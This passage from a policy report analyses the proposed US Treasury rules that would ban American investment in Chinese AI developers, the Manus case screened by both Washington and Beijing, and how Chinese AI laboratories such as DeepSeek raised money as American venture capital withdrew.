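The new regulations would form Part 851. The main differences for AI investors are these:

| Subject | Part 850 | Proposed Part 851 |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Notice, prohibition or neither, depending on purpose and training compute | Prohibition for any AI system |
| Chinese control of a company based elsewhere | At least 50% of votes, board power or equity | Also the power to direct management, by contract or otherwise |
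| Principal place of business | Narrower definition | Includes the place of a company's main activities, wherever its formal headquarters is |
| American executives of foreign firms | Must stay out of prohibited deals | Must also report notifiable deals they direct |
| Notifiable deals that become prohibited | Company is on certain government lists, such as the Entity List | Also if the company or an affiliate is on the Pentagon's 1260H list |

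The draft refers to AI as "super intelligence", or SI, because Trump renamed the technology in an executive order of 29 September 2026. The term does not imply that a system exceeds human ability. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* describes the definition as very broad, covering anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial robots, autonomous vehicles and drones.

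DeepSeek-V3 was trained with too little compute to trigger the Part 850 prohibition, so an American could have bought shares in DeepSeek and reported the purchase afterwards, provided no other test prohibited it. Part 851 would make that purchase illegal. Amidi's subsidiary likewise only had to file a notice about its stake in the robotics company Noematrix. The proposal would prohibit such a deal, and the Treasury could then order the investor to sell.

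The wider tests of control and location are aimed at Chinese companies that move abroad. Rhodium Group links the new place-of-business definition to Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore before the Treasury examined an American fund's investment in it. The control test also fills a gap in the Act. Part 850 covers a holding company if a covered Chinese firm accounts for more than half of its revenue, income or spending, but the Act replaces that financial test with one based on 50% ownership, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). An offshore parent that controls a Chinese laboratory through contracts, without owning any of its shares, would fall outside the ownership test, but the new control test would probably cover it if Chinese managers run it.

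The proposal would give American executives abroad a personal duty to report certain deals. An American on the investment committee of a Singapore fund can now comply with Part 850 by staying out of prohibited deals. Under the proposal, the same person would have to notify the Treasury of any notifiable deal they knowingly direct, even though the fund is not a US person. But Sidley (2026) points out that the Act exempts an American who directs a foreign institution to become a limited partner in a non-US fund, even though that fund might later invest in Chinese AI.

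The 1260H list names companies that the Pentagon considers Chinese military companies. Neither this list nor the executives' duty to report adds much for AI developers, because the proposal bans all investment in them instead of requiring notice. Both matter more for chips. Rhodium Group reports that the proposal would require notice of investments in chip testing and assembly, older production equipment and the connections used in high-performance computers. For example, an American could invest in a Chinese chip packaging plant after notifying the Treasury, but not if one of the plant's affiliates were on the Pentagon's list.

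The proposal would ban outright US investment in Chinese makers of high-bandwidth memory and in optical components for AI data centres. This may affect training more than the ban on funding laboratories, because memory was one of the main bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025, and a laboratory that cannot buy enough chips gains little from extra cash. If American investors have been helping Chinese memory makers expand, blocking them would slow the supply of chips to every Chinese laboratory. Chinese state funds could cancel the effect by paying for the same factories.

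### Why the Treasury abandoned the thresholds

Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury dropped its measures of purpose and compute because AI is advancing too fast for a single benchmark to identify advanced models. DeepSeek-V3 supports this reasoning about compute, because it was a leading open model but its training compute fell below the prohibition threshold. As methods improve, developers can train increasingly capable models below a fixed threshold.

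A flat ban would also close two gaps in Part 850. The rule counts compute separately for each model, and it arguably lets a laboratory with only small models raise American money for its first large one. Under a ban, investors would no longer have to find out how many operations a laboratory used.

These arguments show that the old thresholds were poor, but not that a flat ban was the only way to replace them. The Treasury could have lowered the prohibition threshold to 10^24 operations, counted a company's total computing capacity, or prohibited investment in companies above a certain research budget. Each option would have had its own measurement problems, and unlike a flat ban, each would have required the Treasury to revise the figure every year or two.

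The proposal may also add little control over frontier training. A leading Chinese laboratory can easily afford a run of more than 10^25 operations, and Part 850 already prohibits American investment in any laboratory that has completed one. The proposal would mostly add younger companies, developers of applied AI, and laboratories that achieve good results with little compute. The last group is important if low-compute training becomes more common.

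### Objections to a flat ban

The ban would cover many companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI. For example, a start-up might train a small model to sort product photographs, using 10^21 operations at a cost of about $1,400. Part 850 does not require notice of an investment in such a company unless the system's purpose triggers another test. Under Rhodium Group's reading of the proposal, an American could not invest in it at all. In 2024 the Treasury rejected this kind of sector-wide coverage because of the cost to investors and the wider economy.

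The best reply is that an investor's contacts and standing, the Treasury's main concern, help young companies most. It is also hard to tell in advance which small developer will become the next DeepSeek. This reply is reasonable for a start-up building general-purpose models, but much weaker for a start-up whose software sorts photographs. The final rule could exclude more of the harmless cases by defining "develop" narrowly. Part 850 already exempts companies that adapt someone else's model for most internal, non-commercial purposes, and the Treasury says the proposal reuses some of Part 850's definitions.

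Lawyers expect compliance to become more expensive. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) predicts more obligations for investors, funds and financial institutions with exposure to China. Jason Chipman, a partner at the firm, said in ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) that the rule would require "more substantial compliance programs". Investors should save some money because nobody would need to estimate training compute. But they would spend more on finding out whether a car maker or drug company develops AI, and whether someone in China can direct a company registered elsewhere. They could use the database and the confidential feedback to answer some of these questions.

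It is unclear whether small investments would be exempt from the ban. ABC News reports that the rule would apply only to investments above $50,000. Radar Digital's *US broadens proposal for a veto on AI investments in China* (2026) describes the same figure as an exception only to the duty to notify. On that reading, all covered AI deals would be prohibited regardless of size. The difference matters to an angel investor investing $40,000 but not to a laboratory that needs hundreds of millions of dollars.

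The Treasury would also lose information. Officials now learn from notifications who is investing in Chinese AI. After a ban, law-abiding investors would have no AI deals to report, and the Treasury would have to find illegal deals through its own monitoring. Rhodium Group had expected the Treasury to start with notification for biotechnology, learn about the risks, and prohibit investment in a few military niches at most. The Treasury could have taken the same approach to small AI developers while keeping a prohibition for large ones.

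Chinese sources object on different grounds. Market watchers and business leaders quoted in People's Daily's *Proposed US investment curbs slammed* (2026) argued that the restrictions would neither reduce China's appeal to industry nor benefit either country. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but their first claim is plausible if other investors replace the Americans. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supports the proposal and told the Associated Press that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". That gives a government a reason to stop the money, but it doesn't show that losing only the American share would deprive Chinese developers of much.

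### Listed shares

The proposal would not restrict the largest sums that Americans invest in Chinese AI developers. ABC News reports that it would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. American pension funds could therefore still buy Alibaba's listed shares, but American venture funds could not invest in unlisted Chinese AI start-ups.

An investor who buys shares on an exchange usually pays another investor rather than the company. But demand pushes up the share price, so the company can get more money if it later sells new shares. If American demand raised a listed developer's share price from $10 to $11, for example, selling 100 million new shares would bring in $1.1 billion instead of $1 billion. The extra $100 million would cover the computing for about seven training runs of 10^25 operations each.

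The Act's exception for underwriting makes this route easier. American banks could help a Chinese AI developer sell its first shares to the public, and American investors could buy them once trading begins. A developer that the ban cuts off from American venture capital would have another reason to go public early.

Biden's rule, the COINS Act and the Trump administration's proposal all include the exemption. It fits the Treasury's focus on contacts and expertise. Removing it would also provoke far more opposition than banning private deals. Index funds hold Chinese technology shares for ordinary savers, and their managers would have to sell those shares or check every company in the index for AI development. Political support for outbound screening has so far been for a version that spares most American savers.

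### How outbound screening survived a change of president

Biden began the programme in 2023, and Trump could have abolished it in 2025 but expanded it instead. His administration's America First Investment Policy of February 2025 directed the Treasury to consider extending the restrictions to biotechnology, Wiley notes. The House Select Committee on China led the push for the COINS Act, according to Rhodium Group. Supporters attached the act to the defence bill that Congress passes every year, so opponents could have defeated it at the final vote only by holding up military funding. The law firm Latham & Watkins sees the result as a sign of bipartisan support for outbound screening as a permanent part of national security regulation.

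This is good evidence that a rule on American money going to a rival country can survive politically, but much weaker evidence that limits on funding American laboratories could. Outbound screening affects foreign companies that have no votes in Congress, and it appeals both to politicians who want the United States to win the AI race and to those who worry about dangerous technology. A limit on domestic funding would lose the support of those who want to win the race, and some of the country's richest companies would oppose it.

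Even the flat ban could change before it takes effect. Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official, called the proposal "just the first step in a fairly long process" in the ABC News report. Trump has been negotiating with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, under a temporary truce that they extended in September 2026 and that now runs into January. On 24 October, China's commerce ministry urged Washington to drop the proposal. The ministry argued that the proposal contradicted the two presidents' consensus, and it reserved the right to retaliate, ChinaTechNews.com reported in *China calls on US to drop proposed expansion of outbound investment restrictions* (2026).

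The truce expires before the March deadline, so the final rule could become part of the bargaining. The Act requires the Treasury to issue regulations but lets it choose the AI parameters, so the administration could offer to restore notification for some AI deals without asking Congress. Rhodium Group instead reads the proposal as a sign that competition with China firmly limits Trump's willingness to trade away technology controls. Bessent's choice of a broad prohibition when the Act allowed a narrow one supports that view.

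### Investors from allied countries

The ban would apply to Americans and the foreign entities they control. A European or Japanese fund with no American parent or manager could still buy shares that an American fund could not. This problem is no smaller in AI than in biotechnology, where Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury already worries that American drug companies would lose access to Chinese research while European and other foreign competitors would keep it.

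Suppose a Chinese laboratory wants to raise $500 million, including $100 million from Americans. If the ban blocks the American money and investors from allied countries replace $75 million of it, the laboratory falls $25 million short, or 5% of its target. If allied governments adopted the same ban, those investors could not replace the American money, and the shortfall would be $100 million, or 20%. Chinese investors could cover the shortfall in either case, so allied cooperation is necessary for a large effect but does not guarantee one.

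Europe has moved more cautiously than the United States. In January 2025 the European Commission issued a non-binding recommendation that EU member states review their investors' deals abroad in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology. Governments can use these reviews to see how much money is leaving and which companies it is going to, much as the United States does with notification, but the reviews do not stop deals.

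Rhodium Group expects Washington to press trading partners to align their investment screening and export controls with its own, using the economic security clauses in recent trade agreements. Rhodium also expects complaints that the rules make Americans a liability to foreign employers. A fund in London or Singapore that wants to invest in Chinese AI could avoid much of the rules' burden by keeping Americans off its investment committee. The Chinese companies would then lose the American contacts that worry the Treasury, but they would still get the fund's money.

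## Manus, a start-up screened by both Washington and Beijing

In May 2025 the US Treasury was asking an American venture fund about its investment in Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. Less than a year later, the Chinese government ordered Meta to give up Manus. Manus makes AI agents, programs that plan a task and carry it out with tools such as a web browser. It has never trained a frontier model, so its history is better evidence about which companies a government can control than about the scale of training.

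### Chinese founders and an offshore parent

Manus's founder, Xiao Hong, started a software company in Wuhan around 2015. Engineers at a later company, Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, developed the early version of Manus, and Xiao still held 28% of that company in early 2025, according to a legal analysis published by Chambers and Partners. A related company in Singapore dates from around 2023. The group's parent was registered in the Cayman Islands, according to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025). Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, describes this as a common pattern in which an offshore structure lets a start-up raise money abroad under lighter regulation while keeping access to Chinese engineers and data.

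Manus released its agent by invitation in March 2025, and demand was so strong that people resold the invitation codes. Within about two months, the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round, and one of its partners joined the board. The press put the company's value at roughly $500 million. Manus already had money from the Chinese internet company Tencent and from HSG, formerly the Chinese arm of Sequoia Capital, according to Mondaq's *Outbound enforcement has started*.

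At the rental price used earlier, $75 million would pay for about half of a training run of 10^26 operations, or five runs at the 10^25 threshold where Part 850 prohibits investment. Semafor's Reed Albergotti thought the sum was too small to do much in AI research, but still wanted the government to vet the investment.

### Benchmark's defence

Part 850 had been in force for only a few months, and Benchmark had filed no notice. After other technology investors publicly criticised the deal, the Treasury asked Benchmark whether the rule covered the deal and, if not, why not. Several large US law firms had advised Benchmark that the rule did not apply, for two reasons.

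One was that Manus did not develop AI. The lawyers called it a "wrapper", a product built around models that other companies had trained. Manus used Anthropic's Claude and models from Alibaba, and it only fine-tuned some of them, training them a little further for a particular job.

This argument is strong for a pure wrapper, since sending requests to someone else's model involves no training. Fine-tuning makes it weaker, because Manus sold its product, and Part 850 counts a substantive modification for commercial sale as development. Even then, the investment would need a notice only if the system met one of the tests of purpose or training compute.

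Suppose Manus fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on a billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that would take about 2×10^20 operations, one five-hundredth of the notice threshold. If the base model's original training also counts, a base model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would add 3.3×10^24 operations, and Benchmark would have had to report the deal. Part 850 has no method for adding up the stages, so the wrapper argument may depend on how operations are counted across them, which the Treasury has not settled in public.

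There was also evidence that Manus did more than package other companies' work. Its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, wrote that the agent had shown "emergent capabilities". In 2024 he had published open models meant to reproduce OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Better ways of running a model can improve its abilities without a large training run, and a compute threshold would miss such gains. But Ji's models were earlier work, and his skill in building them doesn't prove that Manus was developing a covered system in 2025.

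The lawyers' other reason was that Manus was not Chinese. They pointed to its Cayman parent company and to its staff in the United States, Singapore and Japan as well as China. Manus also kept its data outside China, on servers run by Western companies.

Those facts do not determine whether Part 850 applies, because it also covers offshore companies that have their main business or at least half their ownership in China, and some holding companies of Chinese firms. None of these tests depends on where the servers are. In spring 2025 the group still had many employees in China, but its shareholdings and accounts are not public, so an outsider cannot apply the tests.

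The Treasury has not announced an outcome, and its only public penalty under the programme is the one against Amidi. Benchmark later collected its profit from the sale to Meta. If the deal was notifiable and Benchmark supplied the whole $75 million, the maximum civil penalty for failing to report it would have been $150 million. The Treasury may have accepted the lawyers' view, or it may only have thought the case too uncertain to pursue.

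### The move to Singapore and the sale to Meta

In the summer of 2025 Manus moved its headquarters and most of its China-based employees to Singapore. It closed its operations in China, according to O’Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta’s Acquisition of Manus* (2026). By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million.

The Treasury began its inquiry into Benchmark's investment before Manus moved to Singapore, although Rhodium Group writes that the Treasury struggled to justify the review after the move. The move could not have changed Benchmark's legal position, because how Part 850 applies to a share purchase depends on what the company was on the day of the deal. In May, the lawyers based their defence on the Cayman registration and the spread of staff, which were already in place.

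The move was more useful to Meta, the next American buyer. On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Neither side disclosed the price, which press reports put at $2 billion to $2.5 billion, at least four times the valuation in Benchmark's round. By then Manus had no headquarters or main business in China, so Chinese shareholders were its most likely remaining link to the country under Part 850. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta promised no Chinese ownership would continue after the sale. Part 850 exempts a deal that buys out every Chinese-held interest in a company, so fulfilling that promise would have protected Meta even if Manus still counted as Chinese.

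### China's security review

On 8 January 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce announced that it and other departments would assess the sale. It cited laws on export control, technology transfer, outbound investment, cross-border data and mergers. In March the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave China. The ministry said it was not aware of this.

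In the end the authorities used a different law, the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, which has been in force since January 2021 and is China's form of inbound screening. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's main economic planning agency, leads the reviews together with the Ministry of Commerce.

Foreign investors must file before they invest in a defence-related business or take control of a business in another important sector, such as key technologies or internet services. Control means more than half of the equity, or enough influence over the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. The review has stages of 15, 30 and 60 business days, about five months in all, and the last can be extended. Officials may clear the deal, clear it with conditions or prohibit it. They can also examine a completed deal that nobody filed.

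Unlike the American outbound rule, Part 850, the Chinese review can cover shares that a foreigner buys on a stock exchange. But outside the defence sectors it applies only to investors who gain control, whereas Part 850 can cover a single share in an unlisted company.

The NDRC published its decision on 27 April 2026. In one sentence, it prohibited the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project" and required the parties to withdraw from the deal. It gave no reasons and did not name Meta. Chinese law does not allow administrative appeals or lawsuits against such decisions.

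According to O'Melveny's lawyers, the authorities chose security review over the laws the ministry had listed in January because it let them reverse the change of ownership quickly. Export controls and data rules do not give a regulator that power. Merger law does, but it would have required a long inquiry, evidence of harm to competition and a published explanation, none of which security review needed.

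### Which country Manus belonged to

Formally, an American company had bought a Singaporean one. Chinese law defines foreign investment as activity "within China", so the NDRC needed a reason to treat the purchase as an investment there. It published none, leaving lawyers to infer its reasoning.

The Chambers and Partners analysis starts from the definition, which covers investment made "directly or indirectly". Engineers in Beijing built the early product, and the same technology and team then moved to Singapore. Because the NDRC referred to a "project" rather than a company, it could treat the research in Beijing, the move and the sale as one continuous event. On this reading, Meta had indirectly taken control of a Chinese technology business.

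The argument's weak point is that Manus had closed its Chinese operations months before the sale, so it is unclear what Meta acquired inside China. If past research in China is enough to establish jurisdiction, Beijing could claim it over almost any company that Chinese engineers started at home and later took abroad. The analysis concedes that the boundary is blurred. Nobody can appeal, so no court will test the argument.

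China could enforce the decision without a foreign court because it had influence over people involved in the deal. At least two of the executives had been in the country in March, if the Wall Street Journal's report is right, and three of the investors Meta had paid, Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, have major interests there.

Manus's offshore structure helped it with Washington but not with Beijing. Part 850 has published tests of registration, headquarters, main business and ownership, so a company can restructure until it no longer meets them. The Treasury's proposal of October 2026 would widen those tests but keep the approach. China has not published how strong a company's connection to the country must be for its rules to apply, so companies have nothing definite to plan around. Honest investors also cannot find out in advance whether a purchase in Singapore is safe. O'Melveny's lawyers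 suggest that some buyers may now want to approach the NDRC before they close.

The two governments also had different concerns. The Treasury worries that American money and contacts will strengthen Chinese technology, while the NDRC blocked an American purchase that would have taken the technology out of China. Zhou thinks the Chinese authorities saw the sale as a transfer of know-how, data and talent to a rival. The Chambers and Partners analysis describes the decision as partly a way to protect the domestic industry and warn other founders.

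### How the parties undid the deal

The NDRC had never ordered the reversal of a completed deal under these rules. The law requires the parties to restore the situation that existed before the investment, but Fortune (2026) noted that by April Manus's investors had been paid and its employees had joined Meta's AI team. Meta maintained that the deal had complied with the law.

Recovering the money looked like the hardest part. Benchmark had already passed its returns on to its own investors, and Frank Aquila, a mergers lawyer at Sullivan & Cromwell, told The Information that Meta would struggle to get them back. The founders first considered raising about $1 billion from outsiders towards a buyback, according to Quartz (2026). Caixin Global's *Manus cuts ties with Meta as Tencent emerges as top backer* (2026) reported that several former investors, including Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, eventually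 bought the company from Meta for $2 billion, so nobody had to reclaim Benchmark's profit. Benchmark, previously the largest shareholder, did not take part, and Tencent took over its stake and became the largest owner.

The buyers' $2 billion went to Meta, so it gave Manus no new funding. Meta recovered most or all of the price it had paid for Manus but lost the company's later gain in value, some of which may have come from Meta's own help. Meta had paid around 20 times Manus's annual revenue, which was then about $100 million. By June 2026 annualised revenue had reportedly reached $500 million, and the buyers paid only four times that.

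To separate the data, Manus announced in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would erase what certain users had generated since 29 December 2025, the day of Meta's purchase. Those users could back up their files and reload them after losing access for two days in August. Since users could keep their work, the deletion was probably meant to remove copies made under Meta's ownership. Manus also cancelled and refunded some subscriptions that had started after the purchase, according to Subscription Insider's *Manus Service Change Brings Refunds, Data Deletion and Outage*.

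Meta cut Manus off from its internal systems in June, but by then its engineers had worked with the Manus team for about six months. Tom's Hardware's *Meta cuts Manus off from its internal systems* points out that no ban can take back the know-how they gained. If the NDRC's aim was to keep the technology out of American hands, the order came too late to fully succeed. It did keep the company, its future work and its original leaders out of Meta. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that the founders were running Manus independently again by September.

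The United States handled TikTok differently. CFIUS reviewed a 2017 purchase by TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, and in 2020 the government ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. After a new law and a Supreme Court case, the business passed in January 2026 to a joint venture in which ByteDance keeps 19.9%. This was simpler than returning a merged team and its software to an earlier state, because new owners took over a business that stayed where it was.

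Manus easily replaced American money. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reported that the company completed a funding round of more than $500 million in October 2026, over six times the size of Benchmark's. The headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund took part. None of the five is an American firm, though their funds may have foreign backers.

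But Manus was easy to fund because its revenue had grown fivefold. It also lost a parent company that could have given it far more computing power than $500 million buys. A laboratory that needed several billion dollars a year for training and had little revenue would find it harder to replace lost funding.

### Chinese limits since the order

On 24 April 2026, three days before the decision, Bloomberg reported that China was considering requiring leading technology companies, including AI start-ups, to get government approval before accepting American investment (Geopolitechs, *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS*, 2026). Such a rule would go further than the security review, because it could stop a minority stake like Benchmark's as well as a takeover. It would not necessarily end American funding. According to The Edge Singapore, people close to Manus thought a joint venture based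 in China could still raise US dollars.

The measures China has published since then deal mainly with what leaves the country. Rules announced on 1 June give officials broad powers over cross-border flows of capital and personnel, CNA's *China imposes 'national security' rules on overseas investments* (2026) reported. They also cover sending technical experts abroad and running training programmes overseas, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026). A start-up that wanted to copy Manus might therefore need permission to move its engineers to Singapore, long before a foreign buyer appeared. On 22 October, the day the Treasury published its own proposal, the NDRC issued revised rules on Chinese investment abroad, which were to replace rules from 2017 on 1 December, Xinhua's *Китай ввел пересмотренные административные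 меры для внешних инвестиций* (2026) reported.

China is also revising its list of technologies whose export it controls. The existing list covers AI interfaces only if they were designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages, which made it a doubtful basis for stopping the Manus sale. A draft of 16 October would add or update 23 AI technologies. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of agents designed for highly sensitive settings such as defence, and of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data. Exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities, could face restrictions. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, well below the size threshold, so restricting efficient models like it would depend on the capability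 test.

If the Treasury's flat ban takes effect, American venture funds will be barred from buying stakes in Chinese AI start-ups, whatever Beijing decides. A Chinese approval rule would then matter mostly for deals that American law still allows, and for investors from other countries if China extended the rule to them.

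## How Chinese AI laboratories raised money as American venture capital withdrew

Manus replaced its American investors within months, but it sold a fast-growing product and never trained a frontier model. Laboratories such as DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax train their own large models and need far more money. Their funding is therefore a better test of whether American limits on outbound investment have slowed AI training in China.

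### How much American money there was to lose

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, provides the most detailed baseline. It used Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-up deals, to count investments in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021. American investors took part in 401 of 2,299 deals, or 17%. Those deals raised $40.2 billion for 251 companies, or 37% of the $110 billion that all Chinese AI companies raised.

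The $40 billion is the full value of the rounds that American investors joined, including whatever their Chinese co-investors paid. KrASIA's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors* mistakenly described it all as money from Americans. CSET could not separate the American and Chinese contributions, but if Americans paid a quarter of each round on average, for example, they supplied about 9% of the sector's funding.

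Funding rounds with an American investor averaged about $100 million, compared with $37 million for other rounds. American investors may have attracted other investors, or they may have preferred large rounds.

PitchBook, another data company, has a much lower estimate. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026) puts rounds with any foreign investor at 9–10% of Chinese AI venture funding at their peak between 2018 and 2021. The two databases may differ in how they classify funds such as Sequoia's Chinese arm, which had an American brand and local managers. The estimates are too far apart to establish precisely how much money the Treasury's rule put at risk.

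### The withdrawal before the rule

American venture investment in China peaked in 2018 at $14.4 billion and fell to $1.27 billion in 2022, according to Rhodium Group's *Big Strides in a Small Yard*. An earlier Rhodium count, which the journalist Park Sun-mi reported, put the peak at $17.4 billion and the 2019 figure below $4 billion. S&P Global's *US-backed funding rounds in China fall to lowest in a decade* (2024) gives higher totals for later years because it counts the whole value of any round that an American venture firm joined.

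| Year | Chinese AI venture funding (Tng and George) | American venture investment, all sectors (Rhodium Group) | Rounds with American venture firms, all sectors (S&P Global) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $17.9 billion | $14.4 billion | – |
| 2021 | $23.3 billion | – | – |
| 2022 | $12.1 billion | $1.27 billion | $8.26 billion |
| 2023 | $7.8 billion | – | $3.93 billion |
| 2024 | $11.0 billion | – | $0.28 billion (first quarter) |
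| 2025 | $10.5 billion | – | – |

By Rhodium's count, American investment had fallen by 91% before Biden signed his order in August 2023, so the order does not explain most of the withdrawal.

Foreign funds also became more cautious because China's leadership tightened its control over technology companies from around 2020, according to KrASIA's *Beijing takes the reins of dollar-starved unicorns*. Axios' *China's venture capital collapse* (2024) reported that Chinese start-ups in all sectors had raised $26 billion by September 2024, 82% below the 2021 peak, and that funds investing in yuan had pulled back along with foreign ones. American investment restrictions cannot explain why the yuan funds pulled back, because they bind only Americans.

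Returns had also worsened. Tng and George show that exits from Chinese AI companies, the listings and sales through which investors recover their money, fell in value from $75.1 billion in 2021 to $8.3 billion in 2023. The median time to an exit grew from five or six years in the late 2010s to nearly ten in 2025, about the lifespan of a typical venture fund.

Political pressure contributed to the American withdrawal before any law did. Members of Congress attacked venture firms over their Chinese holdings, and Rhodium Group found that larger firms with reputations to protect had stopped making new investments in China. Some of the measured withdrawal was only a change of ownership, because Sequoia spun off its Chinese arm, HSG, which kept investing in Chinese start-ups.

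At the end of 2023, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *US Outbound Investment Screening Programme Targeting Investments in Chinese Tech Companies* predicted that the proposed rule would have little effect on Chinese technology, partly because American investors were already leaving. Venture firms seem to have expected little effect on themselves, too. In a survey in Foreign Investment Watch's *Many VCs May Be Underestimating the Full Impact of Outbound Rule*, only 16% of respondents expected the rule to affect them significantly, although most had not yet read it.

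### Attempts to isolate the rule's effect

Nobody appears to have published a study that separates the effect of Part 850 from these other causes. The closest work concerns an earlier shock, the US-China trade war. *Coming to the Rescue* (Chen, Gong and Li, 2022) used difference-in-differences to compare changes in venture investment in Chinese industries highly exposed to the trade war with changes in less exposed industries, so that a slump affecting all industries equally would cancel out.

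Independent venture funds invested less in the exposed industries, partly because successful exits had become less likely. Government-funded venture investors did not cut back, and they supplied more follow-on financing. If state funds responded to the outbound rule in the same way, they would have reduced its effect on the companies it targets.

S&P Global's figures allow a rough version of the same comparison for the August 2023 order. American-backed rounds for technology, media and telecommunications companies fell by 80%, from about $3.3 billion in 2022 to $653 million in 2023. Rounds in the other sectors together fell by only 34%, but their 2023 total includes a single $2 billion round for a clothing company, Nanjing Xiyin. Without that round they fell by 74%, so the gap between the sectors is weak evidence of an early effect of the order.

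Figures from after January 2025 are also ambiguous. China Innovation Watch's *China's tech VC squeeze widens* (2025) reports that in the rule's first quarter, American investors supplied under 2% of the $6.9 billion that Chinese technology start-ups raised, or less than $140 million. Yet Tng and George find that rounds with foreign investors rose from 3.7% of Chinese AI venture funding in 2023 to 7.1% in 2025, and to 21.6% in the first months of 2026. These foreign investors were not necessarily American, and such rounds remained under 3% of all deals, so a few large ones probably account for the increase. Still, the rule evidently did not deter all foreign investors.

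The effect has been even harder to measure since April 2026, when the NDRC told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to refuse American money unless the Chinese government approved it (The Decoder, *China moves to block tech firms from taking US money*). If American investment in those companies now falls to zero, either the American or the Chinese government could be the cause.

### Who paid for DeepSeek

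DeepSeek had no outside investors when it built its best-known early models. Its founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for them, so there were no outside share purchases for an American rule to block.

By 2026 the costs of computing and of AI specialists had outgrown that arrangement. In June DeepSeek closed its first outside round at more than CNY50 billion, or about $7.4 billion. According to 杨 (2026), in *消息称DeepSeek已完成其首轮外部融资，筹集超500亿元*, the main contributors were Liang (CNY20 billion), Tencent (CNY10 billion), the battery maker CATL (CNY5 billion), and JD.com, NetEase and IDG Capital (CNY3 billion each).

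*DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) had named a state fund for the chip industry as the lead investor a month before the June investor list, which showed a smaller role for the state. The national AI industry fund invested CNY1 billion, about 2% of the total, but was the only outside investor to get voting rights.

Everyone else invested through a partnership that Liang manages. They receive financial information and priority in later rounds, but they cannot vote and may not sell for five years. DeepSeek also investigates each fund's backers to keep out unwelcome investors. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang repeatedly told investors he would continue to pursue artificial general intelligence. DeepSeek probably could not have imposed these terms if it had been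 desperate for money.

DeepSeek's next round was twice as large. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reported in November 2026 that the company first sought CNY50 billion, then doubled the target because of demand. It raised about CNY105.5 billion, roughly $15.7 billion, at a valuation of $91.7 billion. Tencent and CATL, the largest outside investors in June, contributed the most this time, about 9.6% each. China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, and an entity under Citic Securities each contributed about 7.7%.

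That one round is about 50% larger than PitchBook's total for all Chinese AI venture deals in 2025. It could pay for roughly 0.3 gigawatts of computing capacity at $50 billion per gigawatt, if DeepSeek could buy the chips. The sum is modest by American standards and would have covered less than five months of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

### Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax

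The other three laboratories began raising outside money earlier, and all of them continued to do so after Part 850 took effect.

| Laboratory | Date | Type | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | February 2024 | Private round | $1 billion | $2.5 billion |
| MiniMax | March 2024 | Private round | $654 million | $2.6 billion |
| Zhipu | January 2026 | Hong Kong listing | $559 million | $6.6 billion |
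| MiniMax | January 2026 | Hong Kong listing | $619 million | $6.6 billion |
| Moonshot | January 2026 | Private round | $700 million | $10 billion |

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University. According to KrASIA, its shareholders before it went public included Alibaba and funds backed by the city governments of Beijing and Shanghai. The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025. Zhipu went public a year later, and a partly state-owned investment bank managed the share sale.

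Moonshot had no difficulty attracting investors either. According to Lazarus, it was seeking $1 billion at a valuation of $18 billion in May 2026, weeks after the NDRC's instruction. The valuation was 80% higher than in January.

These laboratories are part of a wider change in who finances Chinese AI. Government-linked investors joined fewer than ten AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to Tng and George. Across all sectors, foreign money fell from about half of Chinese start-up funding in 2018 to just over 10% in the first eight months of 2025.

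Most of the replacement money had to come from inside China, because there were too few investors from other countries to replace the Americans. Sarah Bauerle Danzman of Indiana University told a congressional commission in her *Statement for the Record* (2024) that Americans supplied more than half of all foreign investment in China and an even larger share in sensitive technologies. Chinese technology companies, manufacturers and state funds could replace that money, at least for laboratories that had already proved themselves.

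### American money in the Hong Kong listings

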